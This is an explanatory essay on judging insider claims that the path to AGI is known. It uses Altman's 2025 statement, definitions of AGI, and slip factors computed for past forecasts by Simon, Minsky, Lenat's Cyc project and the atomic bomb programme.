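# How much weight insider claims of a known path to AGI deserve

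## What is claimed when an insider says the path to AGI is known

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though companies and researchers set the threshold differently. Some of the people trying to build it have said they already know how. The best-known such statement comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

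An insider who says the path to AGI is known is making a known-path claim, a statement that a goal needs no further discovery, only engineering, money and time. People building new technologies made such claims long before OpenAI existed, about thinking machines in the early years of AI research, and about nuclear energy and self-driving cars. Some of these claims came true, but not all. Governments and investors who have to plan for AGI cannot see the companies' internal work, so the record of past claims is one of the few ways they can judge a new one.

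An insider is someone who builds the technology or leads an organisation that does. Altman is an insider because he leads OpenAI, though other people there run the experiments. A forecaster is anyone who puts a probability or a date on a future event. An insider who names a year for AGI is a forecaster, and so is an outsider who has to judge how likely that prediction is to be right.

### Target, method and date

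A claim that the path to AGI is known has up to three parts, and a forecaster has to check each one separately. The target is what the speaker expects someone to build, in Altman's case "AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The sufficiency claim is that existing methods are enough to build it. The date claim is that it will exist by a certain time.

Altman's sentence doesn't say when AGI will arrive. The only year nearby is in a separate prediction that AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own) might "join the workforce" in 2025. In an interview that Bloomberg published the same day, Altman said that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", which means by January 2029, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

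Many readers conflated the separate claims in Altman's post. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined two neighbouring sentences into a single forecast of AGI in 2025. It also treated AGI and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) as the same thing. Other readers took the claim to know how to build AGI as a claim to have built it. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after the post, Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI.

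The sufficiency claim has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, OpenAI could reach AGI by applying methods it already had, with more computing power, data and engineering. On the weak reading, OpenAI had a research programme that it expected to succeed, including some discoveries it had yet to make. The rest of Altman's post fits either reading. He expected more "twists and turns" in AI development, and wrote that OpenAI would have to build things "we can barely imagine now". Only the strong reading fully amounts to a claim that the path is known. The weak one is close to what any well-funded laboratory believes about its own work, so forecasters should change their estimates much less in response to it.

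An insider can be right about the method and wrong about the date, or the reverse. Suppose the chief engineer of a battery firm announces that the chemistry for a car battery with a range of 1,000 kilometres is ready, and that the firm will sell the battery in four years. The firm does sell it with the same chemistry, but after twelve years, because factories and safety tests took far longer than planned. The engineer was right about the method but wrong about the date. Now suppose instead that the battery reaches the shops in year four, but only because a university laboratory happened to discover a new electrolyte in year two and the firm abandoned its own chemistry. The date was then right, but the claim that the firm's chemistry was sufficient was false. Scoring the forecast only on its date would count it as a failure in the first case and a success in the second, even though the engineer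 was right about the chemistry only in the first.

The slip factor measures how far a date claim missed. It is the time a goal actually took divided by the time forecast for it, with both clocks starting on the day of the forecast:

slip factor = actual time ÷ forecast time

The battery that took twelve years instead of four has a slip factor of 12 ÷ 4 = 3. A value of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a value below 1 means the goal was reached early. If nobody has reached the goal yet, dividing the time elapsed by the forecast time gives a minimum slip factor. If there were still no battery after twenty years, the slip factor would be at least 20 ÷ 4 = 5.

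No such number exists for the sufficiency claim, and a missed deadline doesn't disprove it, because the speaker can always answer that the method is sound and the engineering needs longer. The claim clearly fails only when builders reach the goal using something the speaker did not have. It loses credibility more slowly when a field tries the method for decades and then abandons it.

### Why an insider might deserve more weight, or less

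AI companies train and test models for months before releasing them, so an insider who talks about next year may be partly describing a model that already runs on the company's computers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, appealed to this kind of knowledge when he cited the view "from within Anthropic" and the models due in the next few months.

Companies also hold unpublished trend data. They can train a series of increasingly large models and plot how performance changes as computing power grows, while outsiders have to guess the curve from a handful of released models.

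Laboratories seldom publish experiments that did not work, so an insider also has a better idea than an outsider of which obstacles researchers have overcome and which remain despite every attempt.

However, insiders benefit when others believe them. A company that seems close to AGI finds it easier to raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments, so its leaders have reason to sound confident whether or not they are.

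Insider opinion could be skewed toward optimism even if every speaker is sincere, because people who think a goal is out of reach mostly do not spend their careers on it. The opinions then come from those who found the goal promising.

Closeness to a project can also mislead, because someone planning a piece of work thinks about its particular steps and pays less attention to how long similar work has taken other people. Planners can correct for this by forecasting from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. For the battery engineer, it might be every earlier attempt to bring a new battery chemistry to market.

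Insiders can see unreleased models and unpublished failures, which are good evidence about whether a method works. This evidence is less useful for predicting a date, which also depends on money, supply chains, regulation and problems that nobody has met yet. Insiders therefore probably have a larger advantage in judging whether a method is sufficient for AGI than in predicting when AGI will arrive. How much a statement should change a forecaster's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the statement is if the path is known than if it is not.

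### What counts as AGI

OpenAI has defined AGI in at least two ways. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition may require capable robots, because economically valuable work includes nursing, plumbing and driving, but a system could be generally smarter than humans without being able to do physical work.

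The charter's wording also leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most wages paid. Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" does not settle any of this, and journalists supplied different definitions. Time set the charter's definition beside his sentence, and VentureBeat used the looser one. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

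Anthropic has a different target. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei said he dislikes the term AGI and wrote instead about "powerful AI", roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies. A system could meet this definition but fail the charter's because it can't do physical work. A system could also do most paid work better than people do and still be less capable than a Nobel laureate.

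Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence". In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, this meant machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the more recent survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, it means machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a much higher bar. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 round, the median researcher gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same thing, the median was 2116.

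Those two answers are 69 years apart. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The choice of target made more than five times as much difference as that unusually eventful year.

Forecasts can also refer to different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; widely available products use it; and it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

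A vague target makes a claim hard to score because the speaker can declare success at the lowest bar while a critic denies it at the highest. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

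Researchers did not agree either, though they differed more over what "AGI" means than over what the models can do. Musser interviewed several of them that month for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, in Scientific American. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued that AGI had arrived years earlier with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness said that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field in the 1990s, had been using Astra and found it fast but without a creative spark.

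A more precise definition of AGI has drawbacks too. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus have to set concrete conditions for resolving a question about AGI. As Sarma and colleagues note, these conditions describe something narrower and easier to achieve than the broader idea of AGI, so the forecast dates are probably earlier than they would be for that broader idea. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took another approach in 2025, dividing general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory, and scoring AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. These scores can be tracked over time, but someone would still have to show that the ten domains match what a given speaker meant by AGI.

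### How to score a claim

The same procedure works for a claim about AGI, a reactor or a driverless car.

1. Record what the insider said, when and in what role, with the target and any date in the insider's own terms.
2. Find out what happened: whether anyone reached the target, and when. Where the insider gave a date, calculate the slip factor.
3. Ask whether the builders needed an unplanned discovery, meaning an idea or an effect that they did not have and were not counting on when the insider spoke, and without which they would not have succeeded.

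A claim has to be judged by the definition of AGI the speaker had in mind at the time, even if the speaker later adopts a stricter or looser one. If the speaker had used several definitions, as OpenAI had by 2025, the claim has to be judged under each, and the verdicts may differ. Unless the speaker meant sales or social effects, the relevant date is when a working system first exists. Any organisation's system counts, since rivals can also follow a known path.

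If the battery is still missing after twenty years, the date claim has failed. The sufficiency claim remains undecided, though each further year without the battery counts somewhat against it.

The question about discovery requires the most judgement. A better machine for coating electrodes is engineering and the university's new electrolyte is a discovery, but many advances consist of hundreds of small ideas, none of them decisive. Hindsight makes this harder, because people who have seen an idea succeed tend to remember it as the obvious next step. Plans and papers the builders wrote beforehand are better evidence of what they expected to need than what they said afterwards.

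## Symbolic AI: the forecasts of Simon and Minsky, and the Cyc project

Symbolic AI was the dominant approach to AI from the mid-1950s until the late 1980s. Its programs represent a problem with symbols, such as the word "block" or the letter p in a logical formula, and use explicit rules to turn one arrangement of symbols into another. They solve the problem by searching for a series of permitted steps from the starting arrangement to the desired one. A chess program searches through moves, and a theorem prover searches through logical deductions. People write the rules, whereas a modern neural network learns by adjusting a huge number of internal values until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The founders of symbolic AI made some of the earliest claims that the path to thinking machines was known, and they often gave dates.

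### The programs behind the optimism

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It was a program designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon was a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Newell and Shaw worked for RAND.

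The program mostly worked backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked through the axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "if A, then B". If it found one, it took A as its new goal and continued until it reached something already proved. Trying every possible step would have taken far too long, so the program used rules of thumb, which Newell and Simon called heuristics, to choose what to try.

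The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Newell and Simon listed the program as a co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

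Their next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the search method from the subject matter. It compared the current state with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce a difference between them. Someone planning a trip to another city might reason the same way. The difference is distance, a train reduces distance, and catching a train requires being at the station, so getting to the station becomes the next goal. The program solved logic problems and puzzles this way, but it had no general knowledge, so for each new kind of problem a person first had to write down the objects, the permitted actions and which action reduced which difference.

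These results impressed people partly because they showed machines reasoning. The chapter *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important* explains that people had regarded reasoning as the highest form of intelligence since Aristotle. Arthur Samuel's checkers program also learned to play far better than Samuel did. Michie (1973) wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that this helped to discredit the idea that a computer can only give back what its programmer puts in.

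### What the founders claimed

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, working from the conjecture that people could in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement.

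This was more modest than a promise to build a thinking machine in a summer, and it was not a known-path claim, because the proposal listed gaps in theory, including how networks of artificial neurons could form concepts. McCarthy and colleagues were more confident about hardware. They wrote that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher brain functions, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". The main problem, in their view, was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines.

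Two years later, Simon and Newell went much further. In a speech to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, which they wrote together and Simon delivered, they said that researchers now had "the elements of a theory" of how to solve problems by heuristics. There were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and in "a visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech, including four predictions for the next ten years:

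1. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules excluded computers.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics.
3. A computer would compose music that critics judged to have considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or descriptions in words of how such programs behave.

The speech drew an objection from Richard Bellman, the applied mathematician who invented dynamic programming, a method for solving problems in stages. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman wanted a careful definition of what "think" and "learn" meant for a machine. Simon and Newell answered, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein report, that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people, which set a high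 bar for their own claim.

Newell and Simon later named the idea behind this confidence the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a system that processes symbols, such as a digital computer, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence". This is a sufficiency claim with no predicted date.

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Luke Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and face-to-face services. But comparative advantage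 concerns which tasks it pays to give to people, and people can have it even when machines can do every task. Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of all human work and that people would still have jobs for economic reasons, so the technological forecast can be scored as written.

Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal who later helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, was more cautious at first. In 1961, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. By 1967, he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

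Minsky may not have made a more extreme forecast that is often attributed to him. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky had told him to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found good reasons to doubt the article, which was about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as almost ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher Darrach interviewed, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. It would be unfair to count this forecast against Minsky, and his 1967 statement is strong enough to test without it.

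### How the forecasts turned out

The table gives slip factors as of December 2026 and treats a generation as 25 years.

| Forecast | Made in | Time allowed | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 4 |
| Important new theorem | 1957 | 10 years | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | 3.9 |
| Music that critics value | 1957 | 10 years | No agreed date, arguably by 1997 | About 4 |
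| Psychology as programs | 1957 | 10 years | Common in one branch of psychology from the late 1970s | At least 2 |
| Any work a man can do | 1960 | 20 years | Not yet | At least 3.3 |
| AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | 25 years | Disputed | At least 2.4 |

Chess is the clearest case. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon said he was wrong by a factor of four. But his confidence that the methods were adequate looks better than his date. IBM's Deep Blue used a method that Claude Shannon and Alan Turing had proposed around 1950, in which the program looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and assumes that both players will choose their best moves. Engineers improved the method and built special chips to run it, but they did not need a new theory of thought. The main difference from Simon's expectation was that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions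 a second, whereas he had hoped that programs would consider a few promising moves, as people do.

Success in chess also turned out to mean less than many of the first generation of AI researchers had expected, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. They had believed that explaining great chess would explain the core of human intellect, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes.

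When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important and on who has to make the discovery. In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logical "and", "or" and "not". In 1996, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved that they were, which human mathematicians had failed to do. The program was a symbolic theorem prover, but it used techniques that researchers invented after 1957, and a person had posed the question. If most mathematicians would have to call the result major, computers didn't succeed until AI systems began to settle famous open problems in the 2020s, which gives a slip factor of nearly 7.

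The music prediction has no agreed test. Simon had already been told in 1957 that a piece composed by the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was "aesthetically interesting". Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece written by composer David Cope's program for real Bach, though that doesn't show that critics would value the music.

Psychology changed more slowly than Simon and Newell expected, partly because few psychologists could use a computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969, even though its co-founder favoured the new approach. In a typical week in 1965–66, its computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The idea of the mind as a computer spread only when personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. Most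 theories in cognitive psychology might now pass Simon's test, which accepts descriptions in words, but most theories in psychology as a whole would not.

Simon defended the four predictions in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with Rapaport. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons. They hold up fairly well as forecasts of what computers would eventually do, but none clearly came true within the ten years he had allowed.

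The two broad forecasts did worse. AI systems can't yet do all the work that a person can, particularly physical work. Minsky's statement is closer to true, and someone who thinks the models of 2026 have substantially solved the problem could treat 2.4 as the final slip factor. However, those models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of data, so even on that view symbolic AI was not the method that succeeded.

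Researchers had known about neural networks all along. The Dartmouth proposal listed them as a topic, and Minsky had built a small one as a student. In 1969, he and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions had severe limits. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. The eventual solution needed better training methods and far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1960s.

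### Why progress stalled

Search becomes unmanageable because the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. Michie, who ran an AI department at the University of Edinburgh, called this combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher. If each position offers b choices and a program looks d steps ahead, then

number of sequences = b^d

A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, which takes less than a second at a million sequences per second. Looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion, which takes more than a week, and looking ten moves ahead takes nearly 19 years. A machine a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Programs can safely skip many of these sequences, which roughly doubles the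 depth they can reach, but the number they must examine still grows exponentially with depth.

A program that worked on a small problem could therefore fail completely on a slightly larger one. Most demonstrations of the 1960s used games, puzzles or a few coloured blocks on a table, which were small enough to avoid the combinatorial explosion. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that by the late 1970s, researchers at MIT had found that their methods "didn't seem to work" on larger and more complicated problems.

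Knowledge can remove the need to search. In a puzzle that Michie took from John McCarthy, the player must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corners are cut off an 8-by-8 checkerboard. A program that tries arrangements one by one has to search an enormous number of them. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so they cannot cover the board. The difficulty for AI was giving a program enough knowledge to find such shortcuts itself.

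Ordinary language requires even more knowledge. Terry Winograd, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote two sentences in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. In one, the reason is "because they feared violence", and in the other "because they advocated revolution". Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. Grammar doesn't settle this, and as Michie pointed out, the reader needs knowledge that covers almost every part of social and political life.

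Writing such knowledge down in logic caused further trouble. Michie described a toy world with two places, "here" and "there", and a blind robot that could only pick up, let go and move. Its programmers had to state both what each action changed and everything it left unchanged, because logic does not supply the assumption that objects stay put when nobody touches them. With 10 actions and 100 facts, this could require up to 1,000 statements about what stayed the same. Even in the toy world, these extra statements made automatic deduction intractable.

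### Who disagreed, and how many

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, as a report for RAND. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had mistaken some early successes for progress towards their real goal. He argued that people solve problems mainly by noticing what matters in a situation, tolerating ambiguity, and relying on background understanding they could not fully write down, rather than by following explicit rules or checking many possibilities. He therefore expected rule-based programs to do well on well-defined problems and struggle with others.

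After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to agree with other accounts, which portray Dreyfus as badly informed. Dreyfus did word his claims carelessly, often writing that a "digital computer" could not do something when, as other parts of the report show, he meant a computer programmed with symbolic methods. Neural networks, which also run on digital computers, later did many of the things he had described. He also underestimated how well a program could play chess using plain search. In 1967 he lost a game to MIT's program Mac Hack, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion without any of the intuition that Dreyfus thought good play required.

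Dreyfus was an outsider, but some insiders had doubts too. Shannon, who founded information theory and had co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer. Its components would work together in groups, and no single component would have a simple job that anyone could describe. He said designing it might take "very penetrating insights". His account is a fair description of a neural network, and his view of what designing one might take contradicts the idea that only engineering remained.

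At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's sceptical picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times faster than a 704. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, noticed that Minsky's bets had no dates and asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

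It is harder to tell whether Simon and Minsky's views were typical of their field. Muehlhauser read several histories and traced many forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, and a collection of 65 published forecasts includes only five from the earliest AI scientists. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date.

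Other researchers besides Simon and Minsky were optimistic. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines cleverer than people would transform science by 1978. In 1970, he moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years, which put the event 24 years away instead of 16. McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977, he was saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and could take anywhere from five to 500 years.

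In his 1973 memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy still wrote that machines would "ultimately" be capable of any intellectual task that people can do. By then he had withdrawn the date and the claim that existing ideas were enough.

The best evidence about the wider field is a 1972 survey by Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reproduces their answers on when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level:

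| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27 percent |
| 20 to 50 years | 32 percent |
| More than 50 years | 42 percent |

Almost three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, and the largest group expected more than 50. That group was right if AGI arrived in 2026 or is still to come. If the first large language models counted as AGI, as Agüera y Arcas argues, those who expected 20 to 50 years were right. Either way, the typical respondent was much more accurate than Simon or Minsky.

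The survey may understate the earlier optimism, because disappointment had set in by 1972 and some respondents may have been more hopeful ten years before. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), a review for Britain's Science Research Council, supports both points. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Most of them admitted to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment", because they had entered the field with high hopes. But he also found that the publicised predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and that their failure embarrassed the field.

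A funder in the 1960s who listened only to the most prominent optimists would therefore have had a distorted picture of what insiders believed. Muehlhauser guessed that he might have believed the hype if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the subject and had spoken mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledged that he was guessing with hindsight.

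### Cyc

In the 1980s, companies began to make money from expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to one narrow task. A program called R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes. Most people in the industry were selling useful tools and didn't claim to be close to human-level AI. Expert systems were also brittle. A medical program might diagnose a disease in a rusty car, because it had no rule saying that cars don't catch diseases.

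Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the solution was to have people enter into computers by hand the common sense that Winograd's sentences require. In 1984, he began the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a Texas research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. His team wrote down facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people stop buying things when they die.

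Lenat believed that machine learning had failed to progress because programs knew too little to learn from what they read. He expected that if people entered enough knowledge, Cyc could read ordinary text and learn the rest with much less help. On this view, the hard part was the labour of entering that knowledge. In 1986, he estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. In a 1990 progress report, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha argued that the project might be finished in another five years.

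By 1995, Lenat reported that Cyc held about a million hand-entered statements after roughly 100 person-years of work. That was four times the planned number of rules for less than a third of the planned labour, but Cyc was still not ready to learn mainly by reading. The project continued at a separate company, Cycorp. By the time Lenat died in 2023, it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and Cyc held some 30 million statements, according to a 2025 history by Yuxi Liu.

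Lenat had badly underestimated how much knowledge Cyc would need. The project took nearly six times the labour he had estimated and about 120 times as many statements. Slow data entry was clearly not the problem, since he had planned on about 700 rules per person-year and the final figures work out at 15,000. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because many of the later entries were simple facts.

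Cyc could make inferences that other programs of its time could not. In one of Lenat's demonstrations, a user asked for a picture of a happy person, and Cyc found one with a caption about a man watching his daughter take her first step. The caption did not mention happiness, but Cyc combined the rules that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Cycorp sold the technology to government agencies and businesses, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers search patient records.

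Critics thought this was too little to show for four decades of work. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, considered Cyc a failure because it needed an endless supply of new rules and could not learn them on its own. Others complained that Cycorp had published too few independent tests to show how well the system worked outside the company's demonstrations.

Lenat never accepted that verdict. In a 2023 paper, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that large language models were fluent but untrustworthy, whereas Cyc could show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They proposed combining the two. Explicit reasoning that people can check is an advantage, particularly in medicine and law. But Lenat had originally claimed that a computer needed a large stock of hand-entered common sense before it could learn from text. Language models learned from text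 without it, and they now routinely handle sentences like Winograd's.

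## The atomic bomb and fusion power

Douglas Lenat had no theory from which to calculate how much knowledge Cyc would need, but the physicists who proposed the atomic bomb used a theory of their device to estimate how much material it would take. After the war, some of them turned to fusion power and concluded that it faced no fundamental obstacle either. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years after a British committee explained how to build one, but nobody has supplied electricity from fusion in the eighty years since the first British patent application for a fusion reactor.

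### Calculating the bomb

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of uranium-235, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and the chain reaction dies out. Above a critical size, enough neutrons hit other nuclei for the reaction to grow into an explosion. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and it is difficult to separate because it behaves almost exactly like the rest of the uranium.

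Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in March 1940 that the critical size was small enough for an aircraft to carry a bomb. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) put the critical size at about a pound and the explosion at the equivalent of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They called the critical size the "only uncertainty" in their conclusions because it depended on unconfirmed theory, and said an experiment with a small amount of separated uranium would settle it. They were less sure about the industrial side, since nobody had yet applied the new separation methods to uranium, and they could not give a reliable cost.

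Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass, though their analysis was sound, according to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). A bomb was still possible, but it would need more uranium-235 and so take longer and cost more to build.

The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea. The physicist George Paget Thomson chaired it, and its members included James Chadwick and John Cockcroft (Ptak, 2008). The members had started with "more skepticism than belief", the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in the report it approved on 15 July 1941, so shared enthusiasm had not brought them together. By then they were convinced that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would work. They estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that the material for the first could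 be ready by the end of 1943. Engineers could develop the firing mechanism in the meantime.

This was a claim to know the path, with a target, a method, a date and a budget. It was explicitly conditional on "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" arising.

An American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reached a similar conclusion that November. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) expected bombs in significant quantity "within three or four years" if the country put all possible effort into them. It estimated that each bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium. The separation plant would cost an estimated $50 million to $100 million, and everything else about $30 million.

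The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place on 16 July 1945. For the MAUD date, the slip factor is

48 months ÷ 29.5 months ≈ 1.6

The Trinity device used plutonium, but the uranium bomb the committee described was ready about two weeks later, so the slip factor is almost the same for either. Part of the delay came from governments. President Roosevelt did not respond to the American report until January 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014). Counting the committee's 29.5 months from then reduces the slip factor to about 1.4. Compton's committee was more accurate, as Trinity came 44 months after its report, within its range of three to four years.

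The cost estimates were much less accurate. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, spent about $2 billion, at least 15 times what Compton's committee had estimated. The project met the predicted date because the government was willing to pay for the overrun.

Compton's group had made another forecast in May 1941, for a technology that did not get the same priority. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the group expected that with more money, a reactor could power naval vessels in three or four years. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, which gives a slip factor between 3.4 and 4.6.

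### The plutonium surprise

The Manhattan Project's second way to obtain bomb material was to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium also sustains a chain reaction, and it is easier to separate from uranium because it is a different chemical element. The scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, planned to use a gun design for both materials, which fired one piece of material into another to form a mass above the critical size.

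The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would absorb extra neutrons and partly become plutonium-240. This form emits neutrons spontaneously, which could start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together. They would then melt instead of exploding. In the summer of 1944, measurements on plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, confirmed the problem. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to a US Department of Energy history.

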